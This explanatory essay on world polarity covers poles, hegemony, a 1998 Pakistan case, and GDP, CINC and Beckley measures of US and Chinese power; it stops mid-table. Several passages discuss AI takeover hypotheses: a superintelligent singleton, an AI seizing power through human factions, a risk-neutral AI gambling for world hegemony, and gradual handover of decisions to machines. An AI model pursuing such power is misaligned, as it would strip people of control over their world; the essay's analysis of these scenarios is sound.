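# Is the World Multipolar? How Power Is Divided Among States and Firms, and Whether Any Single Actor Dominates

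## What would it mean for one actor to dominate the world?

In the study of international relations, polarity means the number of great powers in the world. A great power is a state strong enough to sustain a serious contest with the strongest state. A world with one great power is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Most scholars call the Cold War bipolar and the 1990s unipolar, but they disagree about the present.

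No actor controls the world, and none ever has. Whether one is far stronger than all the others is a separate and much harder question. People often confuse the two, partly because words like "dominate" and "superpower" are used for both, but a country can be far stronger than every other country and still fail to get its way with a poor one.

### Resources and control

"Power" has two meanings here. Power as resources means assets an actor could use to get its way, such as wealth, arms, technology or people. Power as control means what the actor can make others do, or stop them from doing. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, the political scientists Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) built a research project on this distinction, using the word "influence" for control. They wanted to find out how far an enormous lead in resources turns into control, and a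 definition that mixed the two would have prejudged the answer.

Control is harder to measure than resources because it depends on how much the other side cares about the matter, what it can do in return, and whether the stronger party tries to exert it. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro writes that a sole great power can try to change the world's borders, alignments and distribution of power in its own favour, try to keep them as they are, or disengage and let others rearrange them. A state that disengages keeps its resources but stops using them to control others.

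### Poles

The standard account of polarity comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from the fact that states have no government above them and no authority to command one another. He calls this condition anarchy, though an anarchic world can be quite orderly. Institutions within a country have different jobs and ranks, but states all do much the same job and differ in how capable they are. Describing the system as a whole therefore requires describing how capability is distributed among them. In practice, that means counting the few most capable states, which Waltz calls poles.

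He also predicted from this that states will tend to arm themselves or form alliances to check whoever is strongest, because they have no one to call for help and must look after their own safety. This is called balancing.

Following Waltz, Ikenberry and colleagues define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their ends and excels in all the main kinds: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. A rich state with a weak army therefore does not qualify. The threshold is relative to other states and imprecise. For part of the Cold War, analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union excelled in all of these areas.

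Other scholars set a lower standard. An essay from the Cato Institute objects that great powers have never been equals on paper. They were states that could affect the leading countries' calculations in peacetime and "make a good showing against them in war", which is why Austria-Hungary counted as one. The number of poles one finds today depends partly on which standard one uses, but Ikenberry and colleagues report broad agreement that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s.

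A unipolar world still contains many independent states. Monteiro makes this part of the definition, distinguishing unipolarity from empire because an empire denies its members the legal equality that states have. He also holds that a unipolar world remains anarchic because the sole pole's lead is never complete. Other states keep considerable freedom and can go their own way on matters they care about more than the sole pole does. Robert Jervis, in *Unipolarity: A Structural Perspective* (online 2012), a chapter in a book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, adds that calling the world unipolar neither praises American leadership nor accuses the United States of running a worldwide empire.

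"Hegemony" is a less precise term. Monteiro reserves "hegemon" for a state that controls the external behaviour of all the others, which would end anarchy. More often, hegemony means leadership by one state that sets many of the rules others follow, without governing them. A state can lead much of the world in this milder sense while a rival of the same rank stays outside its order. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) reports that liberal and realist scholars date American hegemony from 1945. They must be using the milder sense, because the Soviet Union was a second pole for most of the following half-century.

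### Singletons

None of these terms describes a world under a single authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world a singleton, a term from set theory for a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

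The United Nations meets neither condition. It cannot tax anyone or redraw a border on its own authority, and its strongest members can defy it.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes a case with no ruler. Suppose the followers of a moral code must favor one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and it may spread to everyone. If the code is also prescriptive enough to make all of world society act in a coordinated way, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, though it is an "agency" only in a very loose sense. All of these singletons could solve problems of global coordination, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely quit on its own.

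So a singleton need not be oppressive, or even noticeable. It could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom worries about what happens if it turns out badly. When a single state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it.

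### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the position just short of this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A participant quotes this wording in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on the book.

How much power an actor needs to dominate the world depends on how much everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate other countries, but the arsenal does not let it run them or stop other nuclear states from devastating it in return.

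Members of Grace's reading group applied the idea to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One called it a model case, in which a few hundred men with superior technology twice beat empires of millions. Others answered that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the example holds despite the rebels, since an AI might also seize power through human factions. That seems right, but it means the Spanish advantage included skill at turning local factions against one another, as well as guns and steel. The advantage was also relative to the opponent, since Spain had no comparable edge over its rivals in Europe.

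A government with such an advantage might not use it, whether on moral grounds, because it is unsure that it has the advantage, or because the gamble looks bad. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain humans here would not restrain an artificial system. People, for example, are wary of risking everything they own for an even chance of doubling it. A participant in Grace's group made the same point about states: a government facing a 50 percent chance of world hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction would probably decline, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might accept. (The group was discussing whether the United States had held a decisive strategic advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons, and did not reach agreement.) This contrast assumes that an AI would be less averse to risk than a government, but it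 could be just as cautious.

### Four positions

Put in order of strength, the terms make a rough scale.

| Position | What it takes | What others can still do | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongest state | More resources than any other state | Sustain a serious contest with it | United States, 1945–49 |
| 2. Sole pole | Being the only great power | Refuse its demands; in some cases deter it from attacking | United States, 1990s |
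| 3. Holder of a decisive strategic advantage | Enough of a lead to dominate the world completely if it chose to | Act freely for as long as the holder refrains | No undisputed case |
| 4. Singleton | Being the single highest decision-making agency | Live their lives, but not threaten the order or overrule it on major matters | None |

The largest jump is from sole pole to decisive strategic advantage. A sole pole has no equal, but the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could overcome everyone else's resistance, even that of states that would rather fight than submit. Poles are also states by definition, while a company, a faction inside a government or an AI system could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage without ever having been a great power.

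The world also doesn't have to pass through the table's rows in order. Governments could negotiate a world republic even if no one could force it on the rest. That would create a singleton without a takeover, if takeover means gaining control that no other actor can resist or reverse. Hegemony has no row because it describes a relationship between a leader and its followers, and the leader might be the sole pole or merely the strongest state.

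The United States of the 1990s belongs in the second row. According to Monteiro, no other state could project military force around the world on a comparable scale. But he also identifies a class of "major powers" that could deter even the United States because each had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. In 2011 he included every other nuclear-armed state in this class: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Some analysts thought the United States had a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a single surprise attack. Even if they were right, disarming Russia would not have given the United States control over the other major powers.

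### Pakistan in 1998

Pakistan joined that class over American objections. After India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, President Bill Clinton tried to persuade Pakistan not to follow. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told him by telephone that he could give no assurances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests*. Clinton then sent a delegation under Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to offer incentives. Sharif's government at first refused to receive it. General Anthony Zinni, who travelled with Talbott, later said that Pakistan's army chief had to intervene to arrange the visit, according to Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation*.

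Pakistan tested nuclear weapons at the end of May. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* records that on 30 May the United States imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan as it had on India. Canada, Germany and Japan also cut aid. An explainer from South Asian Voices says the sanctions had been drastically weakened by October, as the Clinton administration offered relief in the hope of preventing an arms race. It adds that Pakistan was under American nuclear sanctions before it tested, which left Washington with fewer sanctions to threaten.

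The United States, then the sole pole, had far more resources than Pakistan and had made very clear that it opposed a nuclear test. It could penalize Pakistan for testing but could not prevent the test, because Pakistan cared more about matching India than the United States cared about stopping it. Monteiro has this freedom of action in mind when he says that a unipolar world is still anarchic. Bostrom's singleton, which has effective control over the major features of its domain, could have prevented the test without sending a delegation.

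This one failure does not show that the United States was weak in the 1990s. When Sharif met Clinton in December 1998, he recalled that the two "spoke on the phone for 15 days" and insisted that India had forced Pakistan to act, according to the record in the Clinton Library. Although Sharif had defied the United States in May, he still valued its president's help enough to ask Clinton to take a personal role in settling Kashmir, the territory that India and Pakistan both claim.

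### What "unipolar" and "taking over" mean in writing about AI

Writers on AI use the same vocabulary but set a higher threshold for calling the world unipolar. Bostrom defines a "multipolar world" as one in which "opposing agencies have significant powers", and contrasts it with a world that has a singleton. The opposite of multipolar is then a world in which one actor could impose its will on all the rest or already does, so "unipolar" in discussions of AI usually refers to the two bottom rows of the table. By the AI writers' standard the world has always been multipolar, even in 1995, when it was unipolar by the scholars' standard.

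The difference matters for arguments that cross from one field to the other. Even if the world has already had a sole pole without disaster, it doesn't follow that a unipolar outcome from AI would be nothing new, because that outcome would be a singleton.

"Taking over the world" is looser still. The LessWrong forum thread *What do you imagine, when you imagine "taking over the world"?* drew very different answers. One person distinguished total control, through near-universal surveillance and mind control, from the authority Napoleon had at his height, when he might make his brother a king and then be unable to stop him from making a bad decision. Another defined absolute control as the power to veto any deliberate action by anyone and to take any action open to anyone, with neither power diminishing through use. A third pictured a gradual takeover without any seizure of power, in which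 AI systems become cheaper and better at making decisions, people hand over more and more of them, and machines eventually make nearly all the choices that shape civilisation.

A handful of volunteers on one website cannot show what most people mean by the phrase, but their answers fall at very different points on the scale. Napoleon's France was at most the strongest state of its time, and Monteiro notes that it was no match for British naval power. The holder of a universal veto would be a singleton by any reading. The gradual handover is harder to place because it involves no single act of seizing control. If the machines answer to many different owners, or have many different aims, it need not produce a single highest agency. People could then lose control of the world without any one actor gaining it.

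## How is national power measured, and what do the figures show?

A state's resources are easier to measure than its control, but scholars don't agree on how to add up dollars, soldiers and warheads. To call one state stronger than another, an analyst has to decide how many soldiers are worth a warhead, and whether a dollar of Chinese output counts for as much as a dollar of American output. Because analysts decide these questions differently, China has about a tenth as much power as the United States on one common measure and about one and a half times as much on another.

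### Output

The most common measure of national power is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), the political scientist Jennifer Lind explains that GDP is widely used because international organisations publish it regularly and because a state draws on its economy to buy weapons and to bribe, coerce or sanction other countries.

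To compare two economies, an analyst has to convert their output into one currency. The analyst can use market exchange rates, which are the prices at which currencies trade, or purchasing power parity (PPP), which is based on what each currency buys at home. A haircut in Chengdu costs far less than the same haircut in Chicago, so it adds much less to GDP at market rates but about the same at PPP.

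PPP and market exchange rates suit different purposes. According to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the IMF weights countries by PPP when it averages domestic measures such as growth, and uses market rates when it adds up trade balances and government finances. The same distinction makes sense for power. Market rates show how many dollars a government can get to buy foreign oil or lend abroad, while PPP is the better guide for spending at home, such as paying soldiers and building ships. But PPP rests mostly on the prices of civilian goods, which may not reflect the price of weapons such as fighter aircraft.

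Market exchange rates also fluctuate. Japan has the world's fourth-largest economy in 2026, according to 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on the latest IMF forecasts. The IMF expects Japan to fall to sixth in 2027, behind India and the United Kingdom, with only $50 billion separating the three. A modest move in the yen would change their order. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that most exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, will stay at their average over four weeks last summer. The IMF had earlier expected India to pass Japan in 2025, but it did not.

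GDP is an estimate. When Nigeria's statisticians updated their methods to include more of the digital and informal economy, their estimate of the country's 2019 GDP rose by 40.8 percent, although actual output had not changed.

The table below gives current figures for five states and the European Union, which has 27 governments but is shown as one row for comparison. Market-rate output for the United States and China comes from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2026 forecasts. Market-rate output for India and Japan comes from 财联社, and Russia's is the World Bank's 2025 figure, as given in World Report Now's *GDP, current US$*. The PPP figures for 2026 and China's population come from the IMF, and the other populations are rounded. The military figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), except for the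 EU's spending, which is a rounded total for its members.

| | Output at market rates, 2026 ($ trillion) | Output at PPP, 2026 ($ trillion) | Population (million) | Military spending, 2024 ($ billion) | Nuclear warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.64 | 32.64 | 342 | 997 | 5,177 |
| China | 21.55 | 44.55 | 1,402 | 314 | 600 |
| European Union | about 21 (2025) | 30.93 | 450 | about 370 | 290 (all French) |
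| India | 4.06 | 19.19 | 1,470 | 86 | 180 |
| Russia | 2.6 (2025) | 7.54 | 144 | 149 | 5,459 |
| Japan | 4.34 | 7.32 | 123 | 55 | 0 |

The American figure is the same in both output columns because PPP uses American prices as its base. China's economy is two-thirds the size of America's at market rates and 36 percent larger at PPP. The two measures differ even more for India, whose economy is slightly smaller than Japan's at market rates but more than two and a half times the size of Japan's at PPP.

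### The Composite Index of National Capability

GDP leaves out armies, and reliable GDP figures do not go back very far. The political scientist J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. The index is the average of a state's share of the world total in six quantities:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

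A state with a tenth of the world total in each would score 0.10.

CINC has produced some strange results. Lind points out that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the index in the 1970s, just as its failure to keep up with new technology was speeding its decline. CINC also put China near parity with the United States in the 1980s. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, which would make China 40 percent stronger when its output at market rates was about a quarter of America's. India came third, far ahead of Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

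This result follows from the formula. Three of its six quantities are counts of people (residents, city-dwellers and soldiers). Two more, steel and energy, measure heavy industry, in which the Soviet Union excelled. The formula doesn't measure quality, so a ton of steel counts the same whether it goes into a modern submarine or a badly made tractor.

Brooks and Wohlforth, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), argue that an index meant to cover long stretches of history can hardly avoid this fault, because it needs quantities that existed throughout the period, while the sources of national power change. In the middle of the twentieth century, the Soviet Union could meet its challenges by putting more raw inputs into industry. By the end of the century it could not, because weapons depended on increasingly complex technology and rich countries were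 gaining from a global economy that the Soviet Union had largely stayed out of. The indices that analysts used in the 1980s reflected neither change, so they did not show the Soviet decline. An index designed in 1963 also leaves out microchips and the computing capacity that AI requires.

### Gross and net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley has a more basic objection. He says that CINC and GDP both measure gross resources, or everything a country has, when what matters is net resources, or what is left after the country has met costs such as feeding and policing its people. A populous country may produce a great deal and field a large army, but Beckley writes, in a passage Lind quotes, that it "may bear massive welfare and security burdens that drain its wealth".

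GDP can overstate the power of a country with a large population, as it did for China in 1870. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated China's output that year at about $190 billion, almost twice Britain's output of about $100 billion, in 1990 dollars at PPP. Yet Britain had already beaten China in two wars, and British and French troops had occupied Beijing ten years earlier. China's output had to support 358 million people, compared with 31 million in Britain.

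There are two well-known ways to correct for this. Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed the first in 2020 and call it surplus domestic product. It is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at subsistence:

surplus domestic product = GDP − (population × subsistence cost per person)

Subtracting subsistence of $400 per person a year from GDP, in 1990 dollars, leaves China with a surplus of about $47 billion in 1870 and Britain with about $88 billion. By this measure, Britain was almost twice as strong as China.

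Beckley's own correction is to multiply GDP by GDP per capita. Since GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, this amounts to:

Beckley score = GDP × GDP per capita = GDP² ÷ population

One measure of national power multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per capita. Total GDP is meant to capture the country's size, and GDP per capita its efficiency, technology and spare wealth. A country's score quadruples if its output doubles with no change in population, and halves if its population doubles with no change in output. On this measure, Britain was about three times as strong as China in 1870.

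Both corrections put Britain ahead in 1870, but they give different results today. Suppose subsistence costs $3 per person a day at current PPP prices. China would then have to set aside about $1.5 trillion of its $44.55 trillion, and the United States about $0.4 trillion of its $32.64 trillion. China's surplus would be 133 percent of America's, close to the 136 percent for plain GDP. Once a country is well clear of poverty, its surplus domestic product is nearly the same as its GDP. Beckley's measure still penalizes a large population at that point, because it depends on how rich the average person is compared with the average person elsewhere.

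That makes his formula give odd results when a country is rich in some places and poor in others. Suppose a country of 100 million people who each produce $50,000 a year absorbs a neighbour of 300 million people who each produce $5,000. Its output rises from $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, but its output per person falls to $16,250, and its Beckley score drops by more than half. It's hard to believe that the country has lost half its power, since the rich part still has all its engineers and shipyards. Beckley could reply that 300 million poor people are a real burden on a state, which might be true if the state spends more on them than it collects from them.

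China is a country of this kind. Lind notes that Beijing and Shanghai together have about 50 million people, as many as a fair-sized country, and that their incomes are far above China's average. She makes the same point about the Soviet Union, whose GDP per capita peaked at 37 percent of America's. Soviet leaders still built world-class space and nuclear programmes, but did so by depriving their people of basic consumer goods.

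Lind also tested the measures against a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians and political scientists broadly agree. GDP matched the list fairly well, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per capita. GDP per capita alone matched it badly, because many small countries are rich and some great powers, such as Japan before the Second World War, were fairly poor.

This evidence is useful but limited. The scholars who drew up the list presumably had size and wealth in mind, so a measure can pass by reproducing their judgement even if it was wrong. Lind's test also used Maddison's figures, which are at PPP, so it doesn't support Beckley's formula at market rates. The difference between the two is large.

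### China's Beckley score, worked out

China's score as a share of America's is the ratio of Chinese to American GDP multiplied by the ratio of Chinese to American GDP per capita.

| | At market rates | At PPP |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, China ÷ United States | 21.55 ÷ 32.64 = 0.660 | 44.55 ÷ 32.64 = 1.365 |
| GDP per capita, China ÷ United States | $15,400 ÷ $95,400 = 0.161 | $31,800 ÷ $95,400 = 0.333 |
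| Beckley score, China ÷ United States | 0.660 × 0.161 = 0.11 | 1.365 × 0.333 = 0.45 |

China's score is 11 percent of America's at market exchange rates and 45 percent at PPP. Only the exchange rate differs between the two figures. Switching to PPP roughly doubles Chinese GDP, and because the formula uses GDP twice, the score rises about fourfold. The gap between the two rates is wider for India, so its score rises about 22-fold, from 0.4 percent of America's to 8 percent.

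Lind calculates 36 percent for China in 2023, also at PPP. Her figure is lower than 45 percent partly because Chinese GDP has since grown relative to American GDP, from 130 percent in her data to 136 percent now, and the formula magnifies that change. She also converted her figures into 1990 dollars to match the historical data.

The PPP result is more believable. At market rates, Germany's Beckley score is about 15 percent higher than China's, based on the World Bank's 2025 GDP figures as listed by World Report Now ($19.5 trillion for China and $5.1 trillion for Germany). Germany has about 84 million people and no nuclear weapons, and few analysts would call it the stronger country. At PPP, China's score is well over twice Germany's. This comparison is a good reason to distrust the 11 percent figure for Chinese power, though it doesn't show that 45 percent is correct.

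### Armed forces

Economic measures can overstate the military power of a rich country that chooses not to arm. Japan's Beckley score in 1980 was 32 percent of America's, according to Lind, but its military spending was 6 percent of America's and its armed forces were 12 percent as large. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that turning wealth into military strength has become much harder, so even a rich country that decided to arm could not catch up quickly.

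The usual measures of military power are spending and personnel. In Lind's data, China spends 32 percent as much as the United States and has 153 percent as many military personnel. Headcount is a poor guide to which state is strongest. Between 1820 and 1990, the typical great power had 175 percent as many soldiers as the leading state, because Britain and then the United States kept relatively small armies.

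Some analysts divide military spending by personnel as a rough measure of how well equipped and trained each soldier is. By Lind's figures, China spends about 21 percent as much per soldier as the United States (32 ÷ 153). But much of that gap reflects pay, and a lower-paid Chinese soldier may shoot as accurately as an American one. A government could also raise its spending per soldier by disbanding its worst infantry, without becoming any stronger.

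Even China's total military spending is uncertain. Lind notes that China does not report all of it and that its accounting differs from NATO's. China's coast guard, which is active in its territorial disputes, is part of an internal security force with a separate budget. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices would add "well over $100 billion". By SIPRI's figures for 2024, an extra $100 billion would raise China's spending from 31 percent of American spending to about 42 percent.

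Ships and aircraft also last for decades, so a country that has outspent its rivals for thirty years has built up weapons and experience that this year's military budget does not show.

Scholars warn that neither spending nor the number of personnel measures how good a country's technology is or how well its troops fight. Lind finds comparisons most convincing when they work out which of two particular countries would win in a particular mission. The answer can differ between missions. A comparison of budgets does not account for the fact that, in a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting close to its own coast while the United States would have to bring much of its force across the Pacific.

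Nuclear warheads are the hardest item to weigh. The totals in the table include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without those, Russia has about 4,300 in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700. China was adding roughly 100 a year when SIPRI made these estimates, so it probably has well over 600 now. But the first few dozen warheads matter far more than the next thousand. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 50, a hundredth of the American total in the table, yet Monteiro counted it among the states that could deter the United States.

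### Currencies

Financial power, which the measures so far don't cover, is distributed very unevenly. In the third quarter of 2025 the dollar made up about 57 percent of the foreign currency reserves that central banks report to the IMF, the euro about 20 percent, the yen about 6 percent and China's renminbi about 2 percent. Reserves held in Indian rupees and Russian roubles are too small for the IMF to list separately.

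SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, reported in late 2025 that roughly half of international payments by value were in dollars, between a fifth and a quarter in euros, and about 3 percent in renminbi.

The reserve and payment figures both have faults. When the dollar falls, its share of reserves falls even if no central bank has sold any, because euros and yen are worth more in dollars. SWIFT's figures leave out payments that travel entirely over other networks, including one that China has built, so they probably understate the renminbi's share. Neither fault comes close to explaining the gap between China's share of world output, about 17 percent at market rates, and the renminbi's share of world reserves, about 2 percent.

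### What depends on the choice of measure

Here is China as a percentage of the United States on each measure.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Military personnel (Lind) | 153 |
| CINC, 2007 | 140 |
| GDP at PPP, 2026 | 136 |
| Surplus domestic product at PPP, 2026 | 133 |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 66 |
| Beckley score at PPP, 2026 | 45 |
| Military spending (Lind) | 32 |
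| Military spending per soldier (from Lind) | 21 |
| Nuclear warheads, January 2025 | 12 |
| Beckley score at market rates, 2026 | 11 |

Apart from nuclear warheads, China leads on measures of total volume, such as population, steel, and goods and services valued at the same prices everywhere, but trails on measures that use market exchange rates or give weight to wealth per person. So people who disagree about how strong China is may accept the same statistics but differ over how far size can make up for a lower average income.

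The choice of measure matters even more for Russia, which had the world's eighth-largest economy at market rates in 2025 but has the fourth-largest at PPP and the most nuclear warheads of any country. India's place is just as unsettled, since its economy is the world's third-largest at PPP.

Some findings hold under any reasonable choice of measure. The United States and China have the two largest national economies, at both market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP), and the two largest military budgets. The United States spends far more on its armed forces than China does, even after a generous adjustment for lower prices in China, and no currency rivals the dollar. The US Beckley score is more than twice China's at PPP and about nine times China's at market rates.

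No state has a majority of the world's economic output, military spending or nuclear warheads. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates and 15 percent at purchasing power parity, while China produces about 17 percent at market rates and 20 percent at purchasing power parity. The United States accounted for about 37 percent of world military spending in 2024, and Russia has a little under half of all nuclear warheads. The dollar makes up more than half of the world's foreign exchange reserves, the only majority share among the figures here.

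## Is there one great power, two or several?

Nearly everyone agrees that the United States and China are the two strongest states. Scholars disagree about whether China is close enough to the United States to count as a second great power, and whether India, Russia or any other state is close enough to count as a third.

Foreign Affairs (2023) asked 69 experts whether they agreed that the distribution of power was closer to unipolar than to bipolar or multipolar. Of these, 44 disagreed, 17 agreed and 8 were neutral. One of the 17, Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, explained that he agreed only that the world was becoming bipolar, so he belongs with the 44. The experts who disagreed were also more confident in their answers, averaging 8.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for those who agreed (leaving out Yan).

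The editors put "bipolar" and "multipolar" in the same answer, so the survey can't show which had more support. Some experts also gave different answers despite describing much the same world. Joseph Nye of Harvard wrote that military power was close to unipolar and economic power multipolar, and answered "neutral". Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, also called the economy multipolar and the military balance unipolar, but answered "agree". *Will It Get Worse* (Safranchuk, Nesmashnyi and Komarova, 2025), a separate article in a Russian journal, reports that international experts largely see a movement away from American hegemony and towards multipolarity, which is a weaker claim than that the world is already multipolar.

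### One great power

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the world is still unipolar. They measure power by resources and count a state as a pole only if it is roughly comparable with the strongest. They reject multipolarity because no candidate for third place (France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia or the United Kingdom) comes near the United States or China. China is harder to rule out as a pole, and most of their evidence concerns it.

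They doubt China's official GDP, citing the economist Luis Martinez's estimate, based on satellite measurements of night lights, that Chinese growth in recent decades was about a third lower than reported. They prefer figures that a government can't easily inflate. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms took the largest share of profits in 74 percent of industries and Chinese firms in 11 percent. In high-technology industries, American firms earned 53 percent of all profits and Chinese firms 6 percent. The United States received about $125 billion a year for the use of its intellectual property, compared with almost $12 billion for China.

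Brooks and Wohlforth base the military part of their case on what the political scientist Barry Posen calls command of the commons, meaning control of the open sea, the air and space. A state with this control can send forces almost anywhere. They list 13 kinds of equipment that it requires, including aircraft carriers, heavy transport planes and satellites. China had less than a fifth as much as the United States in eight of the 13, and more than a third as much in only two. The United States had 68 nuclear submarines, too quiet for China to track, while China had 12 that the US Navy could follow in deep water.

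Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that if there were other poles, they would be arming and allying against the United States on a large scale, as great powers did against their rivals before 1945 and during the Cold War. But China and Russia have no formal alliance, and in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, China did little for Russia beyond buying its oil. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the American lead has shrunk, and call the present system "partial unipolarity", as opposed to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s.

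The submarines are better evidence than the profits, since a company may earn little either from poor technology or from having many capable competitors. The second problem is common in Chinese industry, where *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind 2025) describes firms competing ferociously over shrinking margins. A country with many such firms would have a low share of profits even if its factories were excellent. The equipment counts are also more than three years old.

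### Shifrinson's objection

The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson uses the lower standard for a great power that appeared earlier in the Cato Institute essay. In *The Long Unipolar Moment* (2023), a printed debate over Brooks and Wohlforth's article, he agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that another country can be a pole without being nearly its equal. Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914, yet both were central to European politics. The Soviet Union never matched American technology overall. Shifrinson says a great power needs enough "good enough" equipment to affect major international decisions, and that China, which had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s, now makes many of the chips the world economy runs on.

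Shifrinson also reads the evidence on balancing differently. He looks for any balancing at all, however mild. The US military budget is approaching $1 trillion, yet American officials and experts still say the country can't meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and Washington has been trying to enlist India and Japan against China. He thinks a sole great power would not need such help.

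*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) argues that far too many states meet this standard. Ukraine meets it, having influenced the calculations of leading countries and fought well in war. Iran and North Korea have met it since the 1990s. Britain and France would have met it early in the Cold War, and China, Germany and Japan later in it, yet nearly everyone calls the Cold War bipolar. If every period counts as multipolar, the term can't help explain why one period differed from another.

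This is a good answer to Shifrinson's wording, though he could exclude Ukraine by requiring a state to hold its own against the strongest state far from home. It does less to support Brooks and Wohlforth's own standard, which is too strict. Requiring a pole to be roughly comparable with the leader would exclude Austria-Hungary and Italy from the great powers of 1900, although historians normally include both. A state that is far ahead may also still want allies. The United States gathered a large coalition against Iraq in 1991, when almost no one doubted that it was the sole superpower. Its difficulty in covering three regions at once is stronger evidence of limits on its power, and Brooks and Wohlforth agree that it faces tougher constraints than in the 1990s.

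### Mohan's definition of a pole

The Indian international relations scholar C. Raja Mohan (2026) defines a pole even more strictly in *The Multipolar Delusion*, as a state or bloc with "comprehensive capabilities to shape the international system", so strength in one or two fields isn't enough. A pole must be able to use force anywhere in the world, lead in technology and industry, hold alliances together and influence the rules other states accept. It must also supply public goods, which are benefits that other countries share, such as safe sea lanes, and withstand shocks to the whole system.

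Mohan finds that only the United States qualifies as a great power. He writes that China has a large economy and a strong position in East Asia, but lacks the bases, supply networks and alliances to fight worldwide. Few international transactions use China's currency. Its development lending has supplemented lending by institutions such as the World Bank but has not replaced it.

He says there has been one pole for the past 35 years, which implies there was more than one before. But the Soviet Union of 1980 probably would not pass his test. It had alliances, an ideology with followers on every continent and a huge army, but it did not lead the world in industry or civilian technology, and its currency was of little use abroad. If China fails for reasons like these, the Soviet Union should probably fail too, which would mean the world was already unipolar during the Cold War.

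Mohan's definition of a pole is also close to the definition of a hegemon. He believes that the United States under President Trump has dropped the responsibilities of leadership while keeping the power. This fits his definition, which depends only on what a pole can do. His other main argument is that governments barely resisted American tariffs and military action in 2025 and early 2026. That concerns control rather than capability, and the United States could have got its way for reasons other than being the only pole.

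### Two great powers

Lind's two works make the fullest case for bipolarity. In *Back to Bipolarity*, she takes the states that historians and political scientists already call great powers, measures how strong they were, and asks which states are that strong today. This method avoids defining a great power.

She starts with a published list covering 1820 to 1990.

| State | Years on the list |
|---|---|
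| United Kingdom | 1820–1990 (leading state until 1890) |
| France | 1820–1990 |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1820–1990 |
| Russia, later the Soviet Union | 1820–1990 |
| Austria | 1820–1918 |
| Italy | 1860–1940 |
| United States | 1900–1990 (leading state throughout) |
| Japan | 1900–1940 |
| China | 1950–1990 |

For each decade with usable data, she divides each great power's score on a measure by the leading state's score. In 1970, the Soviet Union had 44 percent of American GDP and 37 percent of American GDP per person. What she calls the composite measure is GDP times GDP per person, the formula Beckley favours. The Soviet ratio on that measure is the product of the two percentages, or 16 percent. She has 76 such comparisons for the economic measures and 92 for the military ones.

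She then ranks the ratios for each measure and sets aside the bottom and top quarters. The middle half is her normal range for a great power, and its lower end is the threshold.

| Measure, as a percentage of the leading state | Normal range | Median | China today |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

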